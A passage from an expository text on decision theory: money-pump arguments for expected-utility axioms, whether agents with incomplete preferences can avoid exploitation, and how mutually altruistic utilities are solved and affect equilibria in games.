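At offer 4 she can't rank the options, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing B at offer 3 might therefore leave her with B minus a fee, and it can't get her anything she prefers to B, so she cautiously accepts B. That makes offer 2 a choice between A minus 2 and B, and again she might choose either. Refusing offer 1 might therefore leave her with A minus 2, and it can't get her anything she prefers to A minus 1, so she pays the fee of 1.

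Strangely, the rule of caution forbids Ana to exchange A-plus for B even when she is certain that she would then refuse A. Gustafsson grants that this may seem puzzling, but replies that his argument for the rule makes no assumption about what she believes. The lack of such an assumption could equally be a reason to doubt the argument.

Transitivity rules out more than circles of strict preference. Suppose another coffee drinker cares only about taste. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. To turn these preferences into a circle of strict preference, Gustafsson assumes that if she is indifferent between two options, making one of them any worse leads her to prefer the other. She then prefers one lump to two lumps minus a cent, two lumps minus a cent to three lumps minus two cents, and three lumps minus two cents to one lump.

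Gustafsson admits that this assumption is a special case of transitivity, and so partly presupposes what he wants to prove. He therefore offers another argument, which uses three gambles on the same three events.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| G2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| G3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

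G1 is better than G2 in event 1, G2 is better than G3 in event 3, and G3 is better than G1 in event 2. Each pair ties in the other events. If she prefers a gamble that is better in one event and never worse, her preferences form a circle. Both routes also assume completeness.

Suppose Ana violates independence by preferring A to B but preferring a coin toss between B and C to one between A and C. She holds the toss between B and C. The trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee, and says that if she refuses and the coin lands on B, he will offer her A in exchange for B. She knows she would accept, so refusing the fee amounts to choosing the toss between A and C. She therefore pays, although she could have kept her original toss for free. This pump doesn't require completeness or transitivity. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires a stronger version of independence, which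 also rules out indifference between the two tosses, and Gustafsson's argument for that version assumes both completeness and transitivity.

Exploiting the choices in Allais's example takes a different money pump. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two gambles someone holds. Heads gives her a 34 per cent chance of 2,400 dollars and otherwise nothing. Tails gives her a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. After heads, she would pay 2 dollars to swap her gamble for a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, and after tails she would pay 2 dollars to swap hers for a certain 2,400. But before the toss, her overall chances are the same whether or not she will make these swaps: 16.5 per cent for 2,500 dollars, 50 per cent for 2,400 and 33.5 per cent for nothing. Since swapping would cost her 2 dollars without improving those chances, she pays 1 dollar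 in advance to prevent it.

Besides separability and foresight, this argument assumes only that she dislikes paying when it doesn't change her chances of winning each prize. Gustafsson notes that Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger principle.

Gustafsson finds his case weakest for continuity. His example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the second bar. Such a person would pay a fixed fee to remove a risk of death, however tiny. She gets almost nothing for the fee, but not nothing, so Gustafsson calls this "almost a money-pump argument". It needs a further principle against paying a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, which he concedes may be less plausible than the principle against paying for nothing. He also cites a rule for ranking lotteries that satisfies the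 other three axioms, violates continuity and never leads to a sure loss.

Without completeness, Gustafsson still has his arguments against circular preferences and for the weaker version of independence, but together they don't show that a utility function can represent someone's preferences.

### Sticking to a plan

The coffee drinker could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how it might work, and rejects them all as answers to the argument.

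If she keeps to the plan even though she would now rather accept C, she acts against her own preference, all things considered. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids exploitation only by giving up her inconsistent preferences. If the plan makes her unable to accept later offers, like Odysseus tied to the mast, she has used an option that the original problem didn't include. The trader could add that option and make it too expensive to use.

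She might instead have a higher-order preference for steadfastness, or care directly about keeping to plans and avoiding exploitation. Gustafsson replies that a complete description of her preferences already includes any such concern. He also argues that the concern is irrational, because once she has lost the chance to keep A for free, that loss is a sunk cost.

Some concern with lost options does seem reasonable. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about who gets it, but prefers tossing a coin to simply choosing. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, now that Benjamin has had his chance to win it. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, and that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from one given unfairly. This answer seems right,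 but like Broome's test for telling outcomes apart, it depends on a judgement about which concerns are reasonable.

On the remaining account, a person should keep to a plan unless she prefers to abandon it. This doesn't help the coffee drinker, who prefers C to A when the last offer comes, but it does help Ana, because she can't rank the options that would tempt her away. Gustafsson objects that if Ana has no preference for keeping to the plan, abandoning it isn't irrational. But she may still keep to it, and then nobody exploits her.

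### A single choice instead of a series

In 2013 Gustafsson proposed an argument against circular preferences that doesn't involve a trader. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If she is offered all three together, she will prefer another option to whichever one she chooses. Foresight and planning can't help her, because she makes only one choice.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) objects that someone's preferences between pairs of options don't settle what they prefer when three options are available together. He uses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because staying at home would seem cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome.

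A fuller description of the outcomes would remove the circle in Maurice's preferences, but Levy accepts that some preferences will remain circular under any sensible redescription. He argues that even then, a person may prefer C to A when those are the only options but not when B is also available.

Levy's objection shows that the single-choice argument must also assume that adding an option doesn't change preferences among the others. He thinks the objection also undermines the traditional pump. It seems less effective against the version in which the coffee drinker pays the fee in advance and only ever compares two results at a time.

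### Whether incomplete preferences must be costly

Writers on artificial agents have often appealed to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with a utility function, but does not show whether violating them leads to losses. The Dutch book theorems concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps do address completeness, but they are arguments with disputable premises,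 not theorems.

Thornley also proposed that agents with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. If Ana has exchanged A-plus for B, she now refuses A. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she can't rank A against B. The policy will never require her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. That could happen only if every remaining option were worse than something she had given up, and with foresight she would avoid reaching that point.

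*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that incomplete preferences still put agents at a disadvantage, and that agents will tend to complete them. It imagines two people, John and David, who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

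John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose a quarter of the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. With both vetoes in place, John's average utility is 1.25 and David's is 2.5.

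If both gave up their vetoes, David's average would fall to 2.25, so he wouldn't agree. But if John gives up his veto entirely and David gives up his with a probability of one third, they still eat anchovy three quarters of the time, and pepperoni replaces mushroom for the remaining quarter. John's average rises to 1.5 and David's to 2.75. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar bargain is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If they are right, only preferences that a utility function can represent are stable.

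*Why Not Subagents?* presents this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and lists several weaknesses. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the contract, and the argument assumes that they expect the same offers. In a comment on the post, Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Suppose Ana has A and can reach A-plus only by first swapping to B. Under the veto rule, she refuses B and keeps A. If she looks ahead, she makes both swaps and gets A-plus, and her preferences are still incomplete.

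*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) gives this reply a formal basis. Petersen's agent chooses from the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences, picking one that no other such plan dominated earlier. He proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, as long as its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. The result also holds under uncertainty, but if the agent plans without predicting its own later choices, the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

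If Ana followed Petersen's rule, she would pay nothing in Gustafsson's series of four offers. After refusing B, she wouldn't accept B minus a fee, so she would have no reason to be cautious about refusing. She would violate separability, because her choices would depend on an option she no longer has, but she would never act against a preference.

One remaining worry is that such an agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water. For agents that are unaware of some future options, he proves limits on how far their behaviour can come to resemble complete preferences. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule "frontloads" the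 process, so that the agent settles everything when it picks its first plan. That fairly describes a single run, but the agent could have picked a different plan, which an agent with a strict preference could not.

Petersen's result shows that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited if it plans ahead and takes account of what it has turned down. It doesn't show that incomplete preferences are better than complete ones, or that real agents follow his rule. Circular preferences are harder to protect from exploitation, because the coffee drinker has to act against one of her preferences to keep her money.

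The absence of losses also doesn't reveal what someone's preferences are. Gustafsson cites evidence that people don't let others money-pump them continuously, and observes that they may have changed their preferences to avoid it. They may also have kept to a plan or distrusted the trader. A money pump shows how a pattern of preferences can lose someone money under stated conditions, but finding out whether anyone has that pattern requires evidence about their choices.

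## Solving for utilities that depend on each other

In 1881 Francis Edgeworth proposed that a person who isn't wholly self-interested maximises her own utility plus another person's utility multiplied by a weight, which he called a coefficient of effective sympathy. With a weight of 0 she is an egoist, and with a weight of 1 she counts the other person's utility as much as her own. Ana's total utility had this form when she gave Ben's private utility a weight of 0.5.

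Ana might care about more than Ben's own outcomes, though. If she cares how he fares overall, and he is unhappy when she does badly, then his unhappiness is bad for her too. Her total utility depends on his, which depends on hers, apparently without end, so one has to solve for both together. Economists call such utilities interdependent or coupled.

### Two people

Let u and U be Ana's private and total utility, and v and V Ben's. Ana puts a weight of a on Ben's total utility, and Ben puts a weight of b on hers:

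U = u + aV

V = v + bU

These are two equations with two unknowns. Replacing V in the first equation with v + bU gives U = u + av + abU. Moving abU to the left and dividing by 1 − ab gives Ana's total utility, and the same steps give Ben's:

U = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

V = (v + bu) / (1 − ab)

This solution is the reduced form of the system, because it expresses each total utility in terms of private utilities only.

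Suppose that both weights are 0.5 and Ana gives up 2 units of private utility so that Ben gains 5. Her total utility rises by (−2 + 2.5) / 0.75 = 0.67, and his rises by (5 − 1) / 0.75 = 5.33. These results are consistent, because Ana's loss of 2 plus half of Ben's 5.33 gives 0.67, and Ben's gain of 5 plus half of Ana's 0.67 gives 5.33.

We can also follow the regress step by step. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at zero, and each learns how the other is doing a day later.

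| Day | Ana's total utility | Ben's total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.31 |
| Eventually | 0.67 | 5.33 |

On the second day, Ben's gain cheers Ana and her loss saddens him. On the third day, each reacts to the other's reaction, and the changes get smaller. An effect that travels from Ana to Ben and back returns at ab times its original size, which here is a quarter. The total effect is therefore 1 + ab + (ab)² + … times the original, which sums to 1 / (1 − ab) if ab is below 1. If ab is 1 or more, the terms don't shrink and the series has no finite sum.

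The condition limits only the product of the weights. A mother can put a weight of 3 on her son's total utility if he puts 0.2 on hers, because the product is 0.6.

### When the equations have no sensible solution

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, collect three examples of coupled utilities that go wrong, each in a different way.

In one example, each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. No pair of numbers satisfies both equations, because each person's utility would have to be 2 more than itself. If the two people reacted to each other day by day, their utilities would rise forever.

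In another, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. There are now two solutions, since both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1. Ray and Vohra interpret this as two people who love each other and could be happy or unhappy together. Daily reactions tend towards the happy solution: if both start at 0.01, they go to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, and approach 1. But a couple who start at exactly 0 will stay there. If some couples really are like this, knowing what each of them has isn't enough to know how well they fare, and neither has a single utility function over outcomes.

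The remaining example has exactly one solution, but an absurd one. Each person's utility is their own consumption, x or y, plus twice the other's utility:

U = x + 2V

V = y + 2U

Solving these gives U = −(x + 2y) / 3. Both people seem to enjoy consumption and to wish each other well, yet more consumption for either one lowers the utility of both. The economist David Pearce, whose analysis Ray and Vohra quote, explained why two people couldn't end up at this solution. If x falls by 1, U falls by 1, so V falls by 2, so U falls by a further 4. The losses keep growing and never approach the solution, in which U rises by 1/3.

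Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it has exactly one solution and if sufficiently large utilities always shrink when put through the equations. The square-root example meets the shrinking condition but has two solutions, while the last example has one solution but doesn't meet the shrinking condition. Ray and Vohra need coherence for a theorem about the efficiency of games, and anyone who wants to derive a utility function from coupled utilities needs something similar.

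### Romeo, Juliet and spaghetti

The absurd solution draws partly on a puzzle in the economist Ted Bergstrom's *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989). Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and each can read how happy the other is because both have "abdominal hedonimeters" and wear flimsy clothing.

Suppose Romeo and Juliet have one plate of spaghetti to divide, and each one's private utility is the logarithm of their portion, so every extra forkful adds less than the one before. If each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other, each would most like to have two thirds of the plate. They disagree in the ordinary way, because each wants more than the other would choose to give.

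Now suppose each puts a weight of 2 on the other's private utility. Romeo's favourite division then leaves him a third of the plate, and Juliet's leaves her a third. They still disagree, but now because each wants the other to have the larger share. Bergstrom (1971), in *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange*, had already identified this puzzling case. He showed that if we assume this case does not occur, a market in which people can also make gifts to each other has an equilibrium.

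With these private utilities, the quarrel changes direction when the product of the weights passes 1, which is also where coupled utilities stop having a sensible solution. If Romeo and Juliet each put a weight of 2 on the other's *total* utility, the reduced form has a minus sign in front, and both would prefer to have no spaghetti at all. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* (2005) extends Bergstrom's transition point to more general utility functions and to people who may not feel friendly toward each other.

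The requirement that ab be below 1 limits how strongly two people can sympathise with each other's total utility, not how generous they can be. Romeo can rank divisions by his own private utility plus twice Juliet's, she can do the reverse, and both rankings are consistent. But they can't arrive at those rankings by sympathising with each other's total utility, because with that much sympathy each round of feedback would be larger than the last.

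### More than two people

With many people, the weights form a square table, or matrix, called A. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i puts on person j's total utility, and the diagonal is zero. If u and U now stand for the lists of everyone's private and total utilities, the whole system is:

U = u + AU

The solution is U = (I − A)⁻¹u, where I is the identity matrix. If the powers of A shrink to zero, this equals the infinite sum u + Au + A²u + ⋯. The term Au is the contribution from direct concern for others, A²u is the contribution from concern that passes through one intermediary, and later terms come from concern that passes through more.

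Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when such a system gives each person a unique utility function over outcomes. He showed that well-behaved systems have a "dominant diagonal", which means roughly that each person's direct stake in their own private utility outweighs their combined stake in everyone else's total utility. It is enough that each person's weights on others add up to less than 1, possibly after changing the units in which people's utilities are measured. The mother with a weight of 3 on her son meets this condition after such a change, because dividing her utility numbers by four makes her weight on him 0.75 and his weight on her 0.8.

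Economists already knew these equations from the study of industries that use each other's products. Making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel, and an economy can supply both to consumers only if its industries don't use up more of them than they produce. For industries, this requirement is called the Hawkins-Simon condition.

### Who cares about whom

*Taking into account another’s preferences*, a forum post about the same two equations, finds that Ana's choices do not depend on how much Ben cares about her. This seems wrong, because if he would be miserable at her loss, she seems to have a reason not to give. The writer complains that "my intuition screams that maximizing U should depend on b".

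In these equations, Ben's concern for Ana appears only in the denominator of (u + av) / (1 − ab). It magnifies all her gains and losses by the same positive factor, so it can't turn a gain into a loss. Ben is miserable about Ana's sacrifice only if it leaves her worse off overall, counting her concern for him, and in that case she wouldn't make it even if he didn't care about her.

The same is true with any number of people. Ana's total utility, U, is the sum of three parts: her private utility, a weighted sum of other people's private utilities, and a fraction c of U that comes back through people who care about her. She can solve for U by subtracting c × U from both sides and dividing by 1 − c. Other people's concern for her affects only c, so it never changes her ranking.

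Their concern for each other does change it. Suppose Ana puts a weight of 0.5 on her friend Cleo, Cleo puts 0.4 on Ben, and all other weights are zero. Cleo's total utility is her private utility plus 0.4 of Ben's, so Ana's is:

U(Ana) = u(Ana) + 0.5 × u(Cleo) + 0.2 × u(Ben)

Ana would give up 1 unit so that Ben could gain 6, although she has no direct concern for him and may never have met him. Simon and colleagues call this a provocative feature of altruistic models, and it requires at least three people. If Cleo's weight on Ben drops to zero, Ana will no longer give him anything.

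If Ben instead comes to care about Cleo with a weight of 0.5, Ana's weight on Cleo rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and her weight on Ben rises from 0.2 to 0.25. She becomes more willing to make sacrifices for both, because a benefit to either now pleases the other. But if Cleo comes to care about Ana with a weight of 0.8, all of Ana's weights, including the weight on her own private utility, are divided by 0.6, so her choices stay the same.

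This result assumes that the weights are fixed and that concern for others is simply added on. The weights can vary if Ana is choosing between living alone and living with Ben, who would come to care about her. The denominators then differ between her options and can affect which one she prefers. Concern is not simply added on if Ben enjoys his own dinner more when Ana is happy, so that V = v × (1 + bU). Say Ana still puts a weight of 0.5 on his total utility, and she can have 1 unit while he has nothing, or 0.4 while he has 1. If b is 0, her total utility is 1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If b is 0.5, it is 1 and 1.2, so she prefers the second. The forum writer's intuition may come from cases like this one.

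In 1987 the economist Miles Kimball modelled an endless line of generations that each care about the total utility of their parents and of their children, a theory that Bergstrom later extended. The model has infinitely many equations, but they have a well-behaved solution if the weights on parents and children add up to less than 1. If each weight is 0.4, a person puts half as much weight on her children's private utility as on her own, a quarter as much on her grandchildren's, and an eighth as much on her great-grandchildren's, and the weights shrink in the same way for her ancestors. The weight on her children is above 0.4 because her grandchildren care about them too.

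### Private or total utilities

The solution contains only private utilities, and David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued in 2009 that there is no point in letting people care about total ones. In their model of joint decisions, each person gives weight to the other's private utility but not to the other's total utility. Their example was a couple at dinner. If she enjoys her meal, he is happier, which makes her happier, which makes him happier again. Bell and Keeney thought that including this feedback would count the same enjoyment more than once and lead to endless comparisons.

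Simon and colleagues think the objection is legitimate but answerable. Solving the equations together avoids the endless series, much as a game theorist can find an equilibrium without tracing every response to every response. They prefer total utilities because caring about everything that matters to the other person seems closer to respecting that person's preferences. People may also find it more natural to say how much a friend's overall well-being matters to them than how much the friend's enjoyment of a single meal does.

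In the simplest case, each person's weights on their own private utility and on the other's total utility add up to 1. The equations then have a unique solution unless both people put all their weight on each other. In that case the equations reduce to U = V and V = U, where U and V are the two people's total utilities, so neither value can be determined.

For nonlinear equations, Simon and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions for solving equations for some of their variables. At a point where the equations hold, they calculate how fast Ana's total utility rises with Ben's, and how fast his rises with hers. If the product of these two rates isn't 1, both total utilities can be written in terms of private utilities near that point. For more people, the corresponding condition is that a matrix of such rates has an inverse.

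This guarantee is weak because it applies only near a point that already solves the equations, and it doesn't exclude a product above 1, where more of a good thing can make everyone worse off. Simon and colleagues point out that one could also require the product to be below 1, but they consider this unnecessary in practice because an analyst who asks people for weights that add up to 1 won't get a product above 1.

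The number of questions may be a bigger obstacle. With ten people, there are 90 weights to ask about, because each person has a weight on each of the other nine. Simon and colleagues therefore offer a version for groups such as a team of volunteers, where members care about the group's success and not directly about one another. The group's success depends partly on how its members fare. Ten members then need only 20 weights, one in each direction between each member and the group.

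Bell and Keeney were right that mistakes are easy to make. Suppose Ana and Ben each say that half of their total utility comes from their private utility and half from the other's total utility. Solving the equations gives Ana two thirds of her private utility plus one third of Ben's. If she could lose 2 units of private utility so that Ben gains 3, her total utility would fall by a third of a unit, and she should refuse. An analyst who mistook her weight of one half on Ben's total utility for a weight on his private utility would calculate a rise of 0.5 and advise her to accept.

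*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004) adds in a footnote that, under reasonable conditions, people who care about each other's total utilities can also be represented as caring only about private ones. Bell and Keeney's restriction therefore loses nothing when describing one person's choices at a given time, and it can even represent the lovers who push the plate back and forth. (Adding up total utilities across people, however, can count one gain several times.) Total utilities are more useful for explaining why the weights change. A model with only private utilities can show that Ana stopped giving to Ben, but not that she stopped because of Cleo's quarrel with him.

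### What the numbers measure

Adding a fraction of Ben's utility to Ana's requires numbers for his utility, not just a ranking of his options. Romeo and Juliet could get theirs from a hedonimeter, a device that measures happiness. Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, argue that without such a device, adding utilities this way is badly defined, because different numberings of the same ranking lead the altruist to different choices.

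Suppose Ana has 10 units and gives g of them to Ben. Her total utility is her private utility, which is the amount she keeps, plus half of Ben's utility. If Ben's utility is g, her total is 10 − g + ½g, which is highest when she gives nothing. If Ben's utility is 4√g, her total is 10 − g + 2√g, which is highest when she gives 1. Ana's best choice therefore depends on which formula we use for Ben's utility, even though both represent the same preferences, since Ben always prefers a larger gift.

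Measuring Ben's utility with lotteries would settle which numbering is right, except for its zero and unit, which don't affect Ana's choice if she adjusts her weight to match. Ben's utility is 4√g if he is indifferent between 1 unit for certain and an even chance of 4 units or nothing, and it is g if he is indifferent between 2 units for certain and that same gamble. It is a little strange that Ana would then give more to a Ben who dislikes gambling, even though nobody is offering him a gamble. Broome makes this complaint about measuring a person's good on a scale that also reflects their attitude to risk.

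Simon and colleagues fix the scale using trade-offs. If Ana's willingness to trade her outcomes against Ben's is regular enough, it determines how large each improvement in his outcome is within her ranking. They also require Ana and Ben to agree about which improvements are equally large. If Ben thinks going from 1 unit to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 4 to 9, Ana must think so too. This solves the problem for an analyst who can ask them both. It also means that the weight of one half is a summary of what Ana is willing to give up, and nobody could have predicted her gift from that weight and Ben's ranking alone.

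Dziewulski and Woźny don't use weights. They call the altruist the parent and the other person the child, and describe the parent by a function that specifies, for every ranking the child might have, how the parent would rank the same options. A conformist parent always adopts the child's ranking, a contrarian parent reverses it, and an egocentric parent has one fixed ranking whatever the child wants.

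A parent could also score each option by its place in the two rankings and add the scores. Suppose her own order is a, b, c, d and the child's is b, c, d, a, with 4 points for first place down to 1 for last. Option b gets 7 points, a and c get 5 each, and d gets 3, so she chooses b. This method doesn't require measuring how strongly the child feels, but her choice can depend on which other options are on the list. If the list also includes three options that the parent ranks just below a and the child ranks last, a beats b by 11 points to 10. Dziewulski and Woźny acknowledge that any way of turning preferences into numbers will affect the parent's choices, and their main results don't rely on one.

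Those results concern parents with stable core preferences, which they follow whenever the child is indifferent. One parent is more altruistic than another if, whatever the child's preferences, the child likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's. A parent is altruistic if she is more altruistic than an egocentric person with the same core preferences.

Their central theorem is that altruism defined this way is equivalent to obeying the Pareto principle. If the child and the parent's core preferences both rank x at least as high as y, an altruistic parent does too, and she ranks x strictly higher if her core preferences do. When the child is indifferent, this holds because the parent follows her core preferences by assumption. When the child prefers x and the parent's core preferences also favour it, an egocentric parent would choose x, and a more altruistic parent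 can't do worse by the child than that. An altruist therefore departs from her core preferences only when they conflict with the child's.

The theorem doesn't depend on the numbers assigned to the child's utility, but it requires very little of an altruist. "More altruistic" includes ties, so an egocentric parent counts as altruistic too. When Ana divides 10 units with Ben, her core preference is to keep more and his is to get more. They disagree about any two divisions, so the Pareto principle permits her to give any amount. The principle does exclude spite, such as refusing to see a film that she and Ben would both enjoy. But Dziewulski and Woźny use the comparative definition to show that, under fairly general conditions, more altruistic people donate more.

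Their framework also covers only one-way concern, where the parent responds to the child's preferences but not vice versa. They leave mutual concern to future research. If Ana's ranking depended on Ben's and his depended on hers, the regress would return, and dividing by 1 − ab couldn't resolve it because rankings don't supply the numbers a and b.

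## How concern for others changes the outcome of games

What Ana should do for Ben can depend on what Ben is about to do, and he may be choosing at the same time. Game theorists study such situations by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own. People who care about each other have different equilibria from selfish people, but these aren't always better.

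### A prisoner's dilemma between altruists

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here are the private payoffs in one such game, with Ana's first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both are selfish, each does better by defecting whatever the other does. They get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

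Now suppose each adds *a* times the other's payoff to their own. Ana's total utility becomes:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
| Ana defects | 5 | 1 + *a* |

If Ben cooperates, Ana prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3*a* is more than 5, which means *a* is above 2/3. If Ben defects, she prefers to cooperate when 5*a* is more than 1 + *a*, which means *a* is above 1/4. The threshold is lower when Ben defects because cooperating then lowers her own payoff by only 1 and raises his by 4, whereas cooperating when he cooperates lowers hers by 2 and raises his by 3.

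Defection is therefore always better below 1/4, and cooperation is always better above 2/3. Between the two, each person does best by doing the opposite of the other, so there are two equilibria in which one person cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. Their payoffs total 5, compared with 2 when both defect, so moderate concern has helped. But Ana and Ben now have to settle who cooperates, and if each expects the other to cooperate, both defect.

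In a large population whose members meet at random, pairs can't agree in advance on who will cooperate. If each member gives the other's payoff a weight *a* between 1/4 and 2/3, then in equilibrium a share (4*a* − 1) / (1 + *a*) of the population cooperates. At a weight of 1/2, two thirds cooperate and the average payoff is about 2.56. The average rises steadily from 1 to 3 as the weight rises from 1/4 to 2/3. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) shows more generally that more altruism can lower a group's payoff only if the equilibrium strategies are unstable. For strategies to count as stable here, it is not enough that nobody would gain by changing theirs alone.

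The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 stay the same if Ana and Ben care about each other's total utility, because solving the coupled equations only divides both utilities by 1 − *a*². In *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, Jamison (2011) nevertheless finds that a player needs less altruism to cooperate with a selfish player than with another altruist. He attributes this to defection hurting a selfish opponent more, since an altruist takes some comfort in the defector's gain.

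The finding depends on how Jamison measures altruism. In his examples, a person's weights on their own payoff and on the other's total utility add up to 1. With the payoffs above, Ana would always cooperate with a selfish Ben if her weight on his utility were above 0.4. If Ben put the same weight on her utility, that shared weight would have to be above 2/3. The threshold is higher because an altruistic Ben puts less weight on his own payoff on this scale, so a loss of payoff lowers his utility less. If both keep a weight of 1 on their own payoffs, the two thresholds are the same.

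### When partial concern does harm

Corts (2006), in *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare*, showed that altruism can create coordination problems that selfish people would not have. He also showed that, even without a coordination problem, people who care about each other but care more about themselves can end up with lower total welfare than selfish people.

A birthday present can illustrate both results. Ana and Ben share a flat, and she is wondering whether to give him a trumpet. Before he knows whether she will, he has to decide whether to sign up for lessons and practise at home.

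| | Ben takes no lessons | Ben takes lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives nothing | 0, 0 | −7, −1 |
| Ana gives the trumpet | −1, 3 | −8, 7 |

The trumpet lowers Ana's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 3 even if he never plays it. The noise lowers her payoff by 7. Lessons raise his payoff by a further 4 if he has his own trumpet, but lower it by 1 if he has to borrow one.

If both are selfish, Ana gives nothing and Ben takes no lessons. If each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, Ana gives Ben the trumpet whatever he does, and he takes lessons because his gain of 4 outweighs half of her loss of 7. The total falls from 0 to −1 because Ana cares enough to give Ben the trumpet, but he doesn't care enough to forgo lessons. With a weight of 1, he would not take them, and the total would be 2.

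A weight of only 0.2 on concern for each other is enough to create two equilibria, which selfish flatmates would not have. Ana gives Ben the trumpet only if she expects him to take lessons, and he takes lessons only if he expects the trumpet, so either both happen or neither does.

Economists knew of similar reversals in congestion games, where people compete for space on roads or networks. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) looks for them in a wider class that includes prisoner's dilemmas and coordination games.

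Concern within a group can also hurt people outside it. Jamison considers a market with two firms, where production is free and the price is 1 minus total output. Firms that want only profit produce 1/3 each, and the price is 1/3. If each firm's managers instead want to beat the other firm, and put a weight of 1/3 on their own profit and −2/3 on their rival's utility, each firm produces 3/7 and the price falls to 1/7. By the same reasoning, managers who valued the other firm's profit as much as their own would produce 1/4 each, and customers would pay 1/2.

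### Games of love and hate

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ben's act changes Ana's payoff directly. Ray and Vohra studied games without such direct effects, in which each person's utility depends only on their own act and on how well the others fare. If Ben stays up too late, for instance, Ana minds only because it makes him worse off.

Their theorem states that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination of acts would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This holds for love, hate and any mixture. The theorem requires the system of utilities to be coherent, meaning that it has exactly one solution and the utilities don't grow without limit. The system must also stay coherent for any smaller group when everyone else's utility is fixed, and each person's utility must change continuously as the others' utilities change.

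The result is easy to derive for two people with fixed weights. Ana's act determines her private utility *u*, and Ben's determines his, *v*. Her total utility is again (*u* + *av*) / (1 − *ab*), where *a* is now her weight on Ben's total utility and *b* is his weight on hers. She controls only *u*, so if *ab* is below 1, she does best by maximizing *u*. Ben likewise does best by maximizing *v*.

Suppose a joint change lowers *u* by *p* and *v* by *q*. If Ana and Ben love each other, both lose. If only one loves the other, the lover loses. If they hate each other, Ana gains only if her pleasure in Ben's loss is greater than *p*, and Ben gains only if his pleasure in her loss is greater than *q*. Both can gain only if *ab* × *p* is greater than *p*, which is impossible when *ab* is below 1.

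Stronger hatred can make an equilibrium inefficient. Ray and Vohra credit Bergstrom with an example about Hatfield and McCoy, who enjoy whisky and hate each other. Each man's utility is the amount of whisky he drinks, which can't exceed 1 unit, minus twice the other's utility. These two equations have a unique solution, although the feedback between the two utilities is explosive. In the solution, each man's utility equals two thirds of the other's whisky minus one third of his own. In equilibrium neither drinks and both have a utility of 0, but if each drank 1 unit, both would have a utility of 1/3.

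The general proof also works by contradiction. Suppose an equilibrium gives Ana and Ben utilities of 1 each, and another pair of acts would give them 3 each. Ray and Vohra first prove that in a coherent system, a person gains by changing their act exactly when they would gain if everyone else's utility stayed the same. Nobody gains by changing their act at an equilibrium, so if Ana switched to her act in the better pair while Ben's utility stayed at 1, she would get at most 1. The same is true of Ben.

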